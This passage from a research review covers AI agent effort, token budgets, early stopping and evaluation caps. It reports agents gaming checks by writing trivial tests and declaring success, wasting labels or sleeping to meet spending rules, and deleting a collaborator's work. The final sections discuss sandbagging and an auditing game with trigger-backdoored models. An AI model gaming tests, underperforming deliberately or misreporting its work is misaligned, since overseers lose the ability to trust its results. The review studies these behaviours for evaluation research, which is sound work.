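One kind of failure did occur without a cap. After 15 or 25 scripted exchanges about programming, the model almost always failed a task that required new code and runnable tests, often because it wrote the tests as prose examples without mentioning the change. Running short of space probably wasn't the cause, since 150,000 tokens of unrelated text before the question did no harm. The model may instead have copied the style of the scripted conversation. Each task had only five or ten runs per condition, and answers were graded by simple pattern-matching.

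A tight limit could still encourage cheating indirectly. An agent with too few tokens to find a proper fix will fail more tests, and repeated failure is the kind of pressure with the strongest evidence of leading to cheating. Researchers could check this by giving agents Ozer and Nti's tasks with a small stated budget, a large one or a placebo sentence, while keeping the real limit constant. If the small budget increased cheating even among agents with the same number of failed tests, the stated budget would be having an effect of its own.

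## Announced difficulty and agents that stop early

A prompt can also influence effort without a deadline or a threat, by describing the task as trivial, hard or unsolved. This announced difficulty may differ from the actual difficulty, which is measured by how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts. Both may differ from perceived difficulty, the model's estimate, which researchers infer from its comments or activations. For example, a user may call a sum impossible, and the model may begin by writing that it looks tricky but still solve it every time.

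Announcing a task's difficulty could change how much work a model does by shifting the model's own estimate of that difficulty, but only if the estimate affects how long the model works. In reasoning models, the two are only weakly related.

### Calling a question easy and answering at length

*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces S1-Bench, a set of 422 questions so easy that four small conventional models answered them correctly every time in repeated tests. The 28 reasoning models tested on it wrote an average of 578 tokens per answer, 13.8 times as many as the small models.

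Many of the reasoning models opened with a remark such as "This looks like a simple problem." For 18 of the 23 models compared, answers that began this way were longer than the model's average answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may doubt their first impression and explore further.

The mix of questions could also explain the extra length. Models commented on difficulty most often on reasoning questions and less often on text-analysis questions. The reasoning questions also drew longer answers, averaging 714 tokens in English compared with 538 for text analysis. The result therefore shows that a model can call a question easy and still answer at length, but not that the remark made the answer longer.

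The models' activations did contain information about difficulty. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using S1-Bench questions as easy examples and competition problems as hard ones. On a separate set of maths problems with five difficulty levels, the classifier labelled as difficult 28 percent of the easiest problems and 91 percent of the hardest.

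Reasoning length only partly follows actual difficulty. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, a 2025 study of two models, found that both wrote more when a fairly easy question became harder for them, but not reliably on the hardest questions. The study suggests that the models may underestimate the difficulty of those questions or lack the knowledge to attempt them. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), the link between length and complexity disappeared on problems structured differently from the training data.

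Altering a model's internal difficulty signal doesn't have a predictable effect either. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) adjusted the parts of the network that carry the signal, and outputs became longer in some models and shorter in others.

### Experiments that change only the announcement

Few experiments keep the problem the same and change only what the prompt says about its difficulty. Sai (2026), in *When Math Models Think a Problem Is Unsolved*, ran a pilot of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. The model attempted 20 solvable problems under four descriptions: neutral, already solved, a contest question, and possibly an open problem.

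The model got 12 problems right with the neutral description and 9 when told the problem might be open. Part of that gap came from answer formatting, which affected whether the scoring program could find the answers. When Sai asked the model to put its final answer first, it got 11 right under both descriptions. The pilot therefore gives no good evidence that calling a problem open lowers accuracy, though with 20 problems and one small model it could easily have missed a real effect. It also reports no output lengths, so it doesn't show whether the model worked less.

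*DiffAdapt* (2025), a method for saving tokens, begins the model's reasoning on easy problems with "This looks straightforward." It also cuts the token limit to 40 percent of the maximum and makes the model's word choice less random, so any saving could come from those changes rather than the opening sentence.

### Telling an agent that a high score is possible

The most informative experiment on announcements, published by the research group Fulcrum in June 2026, concerns whether success is achievable. It used a task Fulcrum had introduced in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, in which an agent has to learn the preferences of a judge, another model that scores work against criteria the agent can't see. In this version, the agent wrote instructions for a poem-writing model, and the judge scored the resulting poems. Each scored poem used one label from a fixed budget. In each round, the agent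 chose how many poems to have scored, then revised its instructions. The judge then scored new poems written with the agent's final instructions.

An agent can do badly at this either because it stops early or because it learns little from each label. In simplified form:

final score = starting score + labels used × average gain per label

Fulcrum calls the use of labels propensity and the gain per label efficiency. With larger budgets, agents used more labels in total but a much smaller share of what they had. For instance, an agent might use 90 labels out of 100 but only 3,000 out of 10,000, so its share would fall from 90 to 30 percent. (These figures are invented.)

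The researchers then added a note to the prompt stating that "this hidden-judge task is learnable from train feedback." According to the note, some instructions would score near perfect, around 9 on the judge's scale, and an agent scoring around 4 could learn to do much better.

With a budget of 1,000 labels, adding only the note raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on Fulcrum's normalised scale. Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the study, also improved substantially without using more labels.

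The agents may still have done more work. In runs with 10,000 labels, Fulcrum combined the note with advice to try very different ideas and run controlled comparisons. Opus then used fewer labels than before but about 1.3 times as many tokens, and it scored higher. Someone who counted only labels would have concluded that effort fell, even though the agent was writing more about each result.

The note announces that the task is feasible, but it also gives a target of about 9 and describes 4 as a poor score. Without this information, an agent whose poems score 4 can't tell whether its solution is weak or the judge is harsh. The target alone could therefore explain some of the gain, by changing what the agent accepts as good enough. To separate these effects, researchers could give some agents only the target, others only the assurance that the task is learnable, and others a placebo sentence.

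Fulcrum also saw no benefit from a long instruction that told the agent to really try and explained what that means, but did not mention the task. It gives few details of that test, but the result suggests that the information in the note mattered more than the encouragement.

### Four ways to keep the agent working

Fulcrum also changed the software around the agent in four ways to make it use more of a 10,000-label budget.

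| Method | What the software did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder loop | Saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving it | Most agents claimed to have run out of ideas |
| Spending requirement | Told the agent that the final evaluation would unlock after it had used 95% of its labels | Agents used nearly all their labels but gained little from them |
| Handoff | Replaced the agent with a fresh one whenever it submitted | Among the highest scores |
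| Frequent compaction | Shortened the agent's history every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

In 13 of the 15 runs with the work-harder loop, the agent eventually wrote that it had reached a plateau or exhausted its options. It kept replying to the software but stopped using labels, with more than half its budget left on average. One agent had used 3,400 labels when it declared its instructions optimal. Its scores were 5.6 to 5.9, well short of the 9 or so that Fulcrum's note describes as reachable.

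The spending requirement led agents to waste labels. Late in their runs, they resubmitted the same instructions in very large batches, which tested nothing new. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it slept until the requested time was up.

In a handoff, the fresh agent received the saved instructions, its predecessor's summary and all the earlier scores. It kept what the first agent had learned but started with a much shorter history. Fulcrum suspects that a long history makes agents put in less effort, and *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found a similar effect in reasoning models. A few hundred tokens of distracting text before a problem could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent, and longer inputs shortened it by half. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

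Tests with 1,000 labels support this explanation. Agents used nearly all their labels at that budget, so the methods could help only by getting agents to learn more from each label. Fulcrum divided the budget among five agents working in turn, each told that it had 200 labels. Scores rose, and the agents used roughly 2.4 times as many tokens in total. Frequent compaction increased token use by about the same factor without changing the stated budget, so the smaller stated budget may not have caused the increase.

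Shorter histories helped because the agents kept thinking for longer. The gain per token was about the same as in ordinary runs with the note, so a developer who pays by the token would pay for the improvement.

Combining the note and the iteration advice with handoffs roughly doubled scores at every budget. However, the tasks were all of one kind, with only five hidden judges, and Opus 4.6 was both agent and judge in the main experiments. Stopping early may also do more harm here than in ordinary work, because there is nearly always a better poem prompt to find.

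Taking away the option to stop doesn't help every model. In PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI test in which agents try to reproduce the results of AI research papers, a version without that option raised o1's score but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. That version also told agents to work in small steps, which may have affected the scores too.

### Unused budgets in longer projects

Agents leave budgets unused in more realistic work too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate computing power for experiments. It could check all three budgets at any time, and the team encouraged it to use what remained. The people who wrote the two unpublished papers then reviewed the results.

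Both agents spent less than half of the $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after a reviewing agent had again recommended rejecting the paper. Both agents also cut their exploration short. One planned 42 hours of it but settled on a method after five. The human reviewers rejected both papers.

Some of the budget went unused, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have prevented the rejections. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. One agent that received a 24-hour extension used it to run a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

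In a third run, the agent spent its whole budget but still produced a paper with many of the same weaknesses. The researchers gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with software that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The researchers changed both the model and the software for this run, so either may have caused the overspending.

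Larger tasks seem to make early stopping more common. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size. Among runs in which the agent submitted a final answer that failed, they counted those with less than a quarter of the goals complete and more than half of the allowed tool calls left.

| Size of task, in tokens of tool use | Failed answers with most goals unmet and most calls left |
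|---|---|
| 64,000 | 2.4% |
| 256,000 | 15.3% |
| 1 million | 54.0% |

The call allowance grew with the task and was at most about 1.5 times the number of calls in a working reference solution, so an agent with more than half of it left had made fewer than about three-quarters of that number. Some agents may have found quicker methods, but these agents had not come close to finishing. The software summarised their history when it reached about 200,000 tokens, so occasional compaction did not prevent them from stopping early. Fulcrum's agents had their history shortened five times as often.

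An agent can also stop early because it misunderstands who should act next. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max that ended a research task after about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but run no experiment, and it finished with "Ready for your next instruction." It apparently treated the first stage as a turn in a conversation with a user, although the task required it to continue alone. A larger evaluation cap could not have helped, because the agent had barely used the one it had.

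Evaluators sometimes tell an agent to continue when it stops early. Kirgis and colleagues point to PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models within a time limit. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. A score obtained this way is not directly comparable with that of an agent that decides when to stop.

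### When agents should have stopped sooner

Other agents stop too late. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents often have a correct fix well before they stop. Later edits can break that fix, so forcing every agent to continue could turn some successes into failures.

Stating a larger budget can also prolong work that isn't helping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched for answers using a source that kept returning nothing useful. Those told they had 8 actions typically answered at the eighth, and those told they had 16 at the sixteenth. Doubling the stated budget roughly doubled their calls to the failing source but did not improve their success. Unlike Fulcrum's agents, these used the whole budget, but neither group based its stopping point on whether more work was likely to help.

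*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) treats this as a separate skill from recognising difficulty. It found that both people and models took longer on visual puzzles that people found slow. But on the same puzzle, people spent longer on attempts that succeeded, while models wrote more on attempts that failed. One possible reason is that people give up when they think more work is unlikely to help.

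### Getting models to attempt unsolved problems

Telling a model that a task is hard may matter most in research, where the model can correctly recall that nobody has solved a problem and conclude that trying is pointless. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a researcher who asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best known attacks on weakened versions of AES, a widely used encryption method. In the first runs, the model said this was impossible and ended by suggesting a different target.

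The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote its own agent software to look for new ideas and made some progress on a version with six rounds of encryption. The researcher next asked for an attack on seven rounds and, in three more messages over the following days, rejected easier targets and asked for publishable results. After about a billion tokens of output, Claude had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

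The early failures allow a before-and-after comparison for only one project. The first message led to new software as well as more work, and the later messages also ruled out easy results. Anthropic did not run the new software without the encouragement, so the effect of the encouragement alone is unknown.

In the same month, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about 50 years. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* tells the model to assume that a proof exists, not to answer that the problem is open, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says most of the prompt is there to get the model to put in the effort.

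The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so in clock time the model did not follow the eight-hour instruction. But up to 64 agents worked in parallel, so their combined working time could have been far more than eight hours, and further work was unnecessary once the model had a proof. The prompt also told the model to keep pursuing different approaches and to have some agents try to find flaws in every proposed proof. OpenAI published no comparison run, so any of these instructions may have mattered more than the statement about solvability.

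Telling a model to assume that an answer exists is risky if there may not be one, because the model might produce a false proof. This is presumably one reason the prompt required such hostile checking. Similarly, in Sai's pilot, when the prompt presented open or incompletely specified questions as contest problems, the model sometimes gave a definite answer where it should have expressed uncertainty.

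More persistence does not help if the approach is wrong. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes eight hours of failed attempts to solve a maths problem with one line of argument. A simple proof followed within fifteen minutes of a new prompt about what kind of problem it was. One case can't show that the new prompt made the difference, but it fits Fulcrum's finding that a fresh agent did better than one told to work harder.

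### Possible causes in training

Fu, who trains coding agents, hypothesizes in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* that agents may learn to guess what a check on their work will cover and stop once they expect to pass it, because reinforcement learning rewards them for passing. Fu reports that some agents reasoned about which tests an evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task done when those passed.

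Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list. It writes a single test, which checks only that an empty list comes back empty, and then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The function passes the test but is useless for sorting. The agent can do this without tampering with the real tests, so a monitor for reward hacking may miss it.

If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, an agent that is almost sure to pass has little reason to keep working, because more work can hardly raise its reward and could break something. But Fu's account rests on personal experience and other people's studies, not on an experiment that changed the reward and measured when agents stopped. It also fits Fulcrum's task less well, because the judge there gave higher scores for better work. The account would apply there only if agents carried over a habit learned on pass-or-fail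 tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues suspect instead that agents misjudge what they can do in a few hours because they learned from text about people. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but little of that text describes anyone doing so. This could also help explain why agents overestimate how long their work will take, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about half an hour in Codex.

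The opinion piece *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* applies the same idea to hard problems. It argues that models became able to solve them before their training data contained examples of AI doing so. If so, early stopping should become rarer as AI discoveries enter the training data. But the piece also describes a small Qwen model that, after its tendency to refuse tasks had been removed, readily attempted the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi and failed about halfway through.

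## How token limits change the results of capability tests

Some agents stop with most of their budget left, but an evaluation's software can also stop an agent that would have succeeded with more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much these cutoffs lower test scores. They counted inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, in tokens.

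The study covered three Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The software capped each run at 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and compacted an agent's context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

Agents could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the software prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach. In half the runs it also told the agent whether the answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. A run ended when the agent reached the cap, when it learned that it had solved the task, or when a separate model judged that it kept submitting the same answer.

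For tasks marked right or wrong, the score at a budget of t tokens was

score at t = runs with a correct answer within the first t tokens / all runs

A run that first gets the answer right after 3 million tokens counts as a failure under a limit of 1 million and a success under a limit of 5 million. One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller limit, as long as the agent would have worked the same way under that limit.

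### Gains on each benchmark

The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger one in this study. The gains are averaged over the six models and given in percentage points, or in points out of 100 for HealthBench.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
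| FrontierMath | 12 advanced maths problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 programming tasks | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

With only twelve problems, the FrontierMath gain amounts to about 1.4 problems per attempt at the whole set. It also varied widely between models.

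The TerminalBench figure probably understates the effect of the usual limits. The benchmark limits time rather than tokens, allowing from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted the longest limit to 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from there, although most tasks allow far less time. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, uses a lower baseline of 1 million tokens and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent.

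On Humanity's Last Exam, some of the gain came from having more guesses. The usual test accepts one answer, but here a run counted as correct if any of its answers was right. The gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a user, who would not know which answer to trust without the answer key. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

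### Where extra tokens help

AISI argues that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. The HealthBench results fit this explanation well. A model giving medical advice in a conversation cannot test it, and all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Resubmitting did help, but 90 percent of that improvement came within three submissions, and three short answers can fit into the usual budget.

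Two other benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Agents gained almost 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam without any tools, but almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, where they could run code. The reasons runs ended help explain the SWE-Bench Pro result. The figures below are percentages of the runs in which agents received feedback.

| Benchmark | Solved | Repeated the same answer | Reached the cap | Most that a larger cap alone could give |
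|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 64.7 | 30.3 | 5.0 | 69.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5 | 46.2 | 4.2 | 53.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7 | 31.0 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| TerminalBench | 65.8 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 79.0 |

A larger cap can change only the runs that reached the old one, so the last column shows the score if all of those runs had been solved. On SWE-Bench Pro, removing the cap could have added at most 0.3 points. Nearly all the unsolved runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same wrong answer. Different software, such as a system that hands the task to a fresh agent, might have helped those runs.

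A low score can also have causes other than a small token budget. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests whether coding agents cope when the files they are working on change partway through. Between 500,000 and 4 million tokens, each doubling of the budget added 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points for the five systems tested. Going from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total, and the best system still scored only about 12 percent. Some agents passed the original tests but deleted a collaborator's valid work, which a bigger budget does not prevent.

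### Cyber tests with 50 million tokens

AISI had found signs of the problem earlier, in tests it ran with the security company Irregular in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and that they solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. If S(B) is the success rate at a budget of B tokens and g is the gain per doubling, then

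S(B) = S(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

where B₀ is a smaller budget for comparison. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so g would be about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take a further 50 million tokens per attempt. The pattern can't continue forever, since success cannot exceed 100 percent, but McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models with results on AISI's set of 71 short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. Those scores are therefore lower bounds.

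A low token cap can lead evaluators to underestimate how fast models are improving, as well as what they can do now. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, meaning how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the strongest models, it put the horizon on cyber tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the upward trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens.

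### Why a fixed cap hides success on long tasks

Longer tasks generally need more tokens. To measure this, AISI combined 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, with 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it took the fewest tokens with which any tested agent had succeeded and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was a power law:

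fewest tokens = a × (human time)^k

The fitted exponent k was roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI has not published the constant a, but one of its tests allows a rough estimate. The test is a simulated network exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Putting 20 hours and 30 million tokens into the formula gives these requirements for shorter tasks:

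| Human time | Tokens needed if k = 1.0 | Tokens needed if k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | 3.7 million |
| 4 hours | 6.0 million | 9.7 million |
| 16 hours | 24.0 million | 25.7 million |

Suppose a test has ten tasks of each length, and a model can solve all thirty if it has enough tokens. With a cap of 50 million tokens, it scores 100 percent. With a cap of 10 million, it scores 67 percent because it runs out of tokens on every 16-hour task. With a cap of 2.5 million, it scores 33 percent if k is 1 and zero if k is 0.7. Someone who saw only the 67 percent score might conclude that the model cannot do 16-hour tasks.

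Real token caps probably hide more than this at a given task length, because the formula describes the success that used the fewest tokens across all agents, and most runs need more. But a lack of ability also stops models on long tasks. If tokens were the only obstacle, a 20-fold increase in the budget would lengthen the time horizon at least 20-fold, whereas AISI's estimate grew about sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14.

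The fit leaves out tasks that no agent solved within the available budget, which may make the requirements for long tasks look too low. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. For token use to grow roughly 1,000-fold from a one-minute task to an hour-long one, the exponent would need to be about 1.7, well above the fitted range. The evidence supports the general pattern better than it supports any particular number of tokens per hour.

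### Caps that the model does not know about

McFadyen and colleagues do not report telling the models their token budgets. None of the reproduced messages that agents received after submitting an answer mentions a limit, but the paper does not include the full opening instructions. The study shows how caps affect scores, but its method cannot detect any effect of announcing them, because the researchers calculated the score at every smaller budget from the same long runs. A model's score at 1 million tokens, for example, comes from a run in which it had no reason to think it had only 1 million.

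An announced budget could cause a second loss. Under a silent cap of B tokens, a model can solve a task that needs N tokens as long as N is no larger than B. If the evaluator states the budget, the model may plan an attempt of only P tokens. It can then succeed only if

N ≤ the smaller of P and B

In the thirty-task test with k = 1 and a cap of 10 million tokens, the cap alone makes the model fail the ten 16-hour tasks. If the model is also told that it has 10 million tokens and responds by stopping at 5 million, it fails the ten 4-hour tasks as well, and its score falls from 67 to 33 percent. Raising the cap without changing the stated budget would not let it complete either group of tasks, because it would still stop at 5 million.

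Whether this happens probably depends on the model. Anthropic warns that Claude may reduce the scope of its work when a task budget is too small, but the agent in the program-repair experiment did about as well with an announced cap as with a placebo.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) includes a small test that separated the stated token budget from the enforced one. A locally run open-weight model had to build working simulations of power converters. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, it succeeded in 1 of 48 runs and returned the empty template unchanged in 26. With a cap of 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62. In four other runs, the instructions still said "115k" but the enforced cap was 230,000. The model succeeded in all four, compared with 1 of 8 runs on the same two tasks under the smaller cap.

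The larger cap therefore helped even though the model was still told the smaller number. Four runs are too few to rule out a moderate loss from stating the smaller number, but they show no sign of one. Adding a countdown to every tool result did not significantly change the success rate either (12 of 16 runs with it, 14 of 24 without), though far fewer runs with the countdown ended at the cap.

A visible budget may even improve scores. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on bookkeeping tasks with a cap of 5 million tokens and showed them how many remained at every step. Three models scored slightly higher this way than with unlimited tokens. Benchek and colleagues suggest that a visible limit pushes a model to commit to an answer, while a model with no limit keeps exploring after it has found its best one. The comparison was between a visible cap and no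 cap, so it does not show whether a hidden cap would have worked as well.

### What an evaluation report should state

A reader who sees only a score of 67 percent cannot tell whether the model lacked ability, ran out of tokens or did less work than it could have. The table below lists items that help separate these explanations, and its last column gives each item for the TerminalBench runs with feedback.

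| What to report | What it helps a reader judge | TerminalBench example |
|---|---|---|
| The cap | Whether the task could fit within the budget | 10 million tokens per run |
| What the model was told | Whether it may have planned a smaller attempt | Not reported |
| The effort setting | Whether a trained control limited its work | High for GPT models, extra-high for Claude models |
| Tokens used | How close runs came to the cap | A curve of success against tokens |
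| Why each run ended | Whether a larger cap could have helped | 65.8% solved, 21.0% repeated answers, 13.2% reached the cap |

If many runs reached the token cap, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. If few did, the evaluator should next check the effort setting and what the model was told, because either could have made it stop early. Even a complete report cannot rule out deliberate underperformance.

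The report also needs to say how tokens were counted. McFadyen and colleagues count text again each time it is resent. Under a similar rule, input made up 99 percent of all tokens in 693 of the power-electronics runs. The hardware could reuse earlier work for most of that input and had to process only 6 percent of the total from scratch. A cap of 10 million total tokens can therefore be much tighter than a cap of 1 million output tokens.

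The report should also say whether the evaluator made agents continue after they stopped. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), for example, resumed the session whenever an agent stopped short of its target of 100 million tokens per task.

Counting the tokens a model used also can't replace testing it at several budgets. When Benchek and colleagues raised the budget from $1 to $50 per task, scores rose. But within any one budget, models scored lower on the tasks where they spent more, presumably because those tasks were harder.

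Published evaluations often omit even basic limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including research papers, developers' model reports and leaderboards. They found that 69 percent reported no token budget, 77 percent no time limit and 93 percent no limit on turns. Nearly half omitted the number of answers a model could submit. The survey did not record whether evaluators had told the models their budgets.

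### The cost of large budgets

Testing with large token caps is expensive mainly because an evaluator needs many runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens for each model. In its March tests, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, 535 runs would cost about $5,000, which a government institute can afford more easily than a university group testing a dozen models.

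Evaluators can save some of this compute. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart by fitting a statistical model to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs cannot fully replace long ones. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. It eliminated 57 to 97 percent of planned runs on several public benchmarks. The tool reduces the number of runs without lowering the token limit on each one, so it does not leave more attempts unfinished. Evaluations that start with only a few runs per task would save less.

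A small cap can also be a false economy. The power-electronics agent used eight to fourteen times less energy per solved task when the researchers doubled its cap, because it stopped wasting nearly every run. Irregular uses a similar measure for money:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The total number of tokens used per successful attempt, counting those spent on failures, usually falls at first as the token cap rises and more attempts succeed. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed.

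A common objection to large budgets is that users have limited budgets too. A company that will spend only $2 on each task learns little from a score obtained with $50. This is a good reason to report the score at $2, and some evaluations are designed for such cases, but it does not justify assuming that everyone will spend so little, especially where the alternative is human labour. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that agents spend at most a few dollars per attempt on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, while each task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars.

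Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the cost of running agents is rising. Agents may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same job. Only the second makes agents worse value compared with human labour. A budget that seems high for a ten-minute task may be low for one that would take an expert two days. METR (2026) has proposed a measure called an expenditure horizon, which compares the returns from spending more on an agent with the returns from spending on human labour.

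Safety decisions often call for tests with a large token budget, because they have to account for the best-funded person who might use the model, and because prices per token tend to fall. The same test can also help the company with $2 to spend, because a long run in which the agent isn't told its limit shows what it had achieved at every smaller budget. This works only if the agent would behave the same way on the smaller budget, so the evaluator has to run a separate test if the company plans to tell its agent about the $2 limit or use a lower effort setting.

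## Telling low effort apart from sandbagging

Checking why each run ended can often rule out a tight cap as the cause of low effort, but it cannot show whether an agent that stopped early was satisficing or sandbagging.

### What counts as sandbagging

Researchers agree that a sandbagging model scores below its ability, but they differ on what else the word requires. Some definitions include a motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, describes models that understate their abilities when doing so may be in their interests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a system that might "intentionally, selectively underperform" when it can tell it is being tested before release, perhaps to avoid new safeguards. The card separates this from "mundane" underperformance, such as ordinary refusals.

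Other definitions leave the motive out. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, calls sandbagging "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations", which would include a model that does badly because its prompt tells it to. Many experiments give the model such an instruction. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the paper that first applied the term to AI told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. Such an experiment shows that a model can hold back selectively, but not that it would do so on its own.

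Models can sandbag on tasks other than capability tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability from withholding effort on safety work, such as reviewing code for security flaws. In the second case, deliberate low effort is itself sandbagging.

A low effort setting that an evaluator chooses and reports is not sandbagging under any of these definitions, because nobody is hiding anything. But a developer could test a model at low effort to get a reassuring score, not disclose the setting, and then sell the model at high effort. The strategy would then be the developer's rather than the model's. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model "or its handlers" can shape evaluation scores.

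Some writers already use "sandbagging" to describe a developer's decision to limit its model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards that "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Users would not know when this happened. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* calls it "deliberately triggered sandbagging". Anthropic changed the safeguards within two days. They applied to users' requests rather than to a test, but an outside evaluator who tested Fable on frontier LLM development could have underestimated it.

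Publishing the effort setting and safeguards would largely solve the problem when the strategy comes from the developer, but it would not reveal a strategy that comes from the model.

### An auditing game with five models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators can recognise a model that hides its abilities. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team of about four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

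The red team trained two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the input contained a secret trigger. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one test, which confirmed that the ability was still there. This training imitates sandbagging without requiring the model to have a motive. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them, as well as Oak, harmless quirks that might attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

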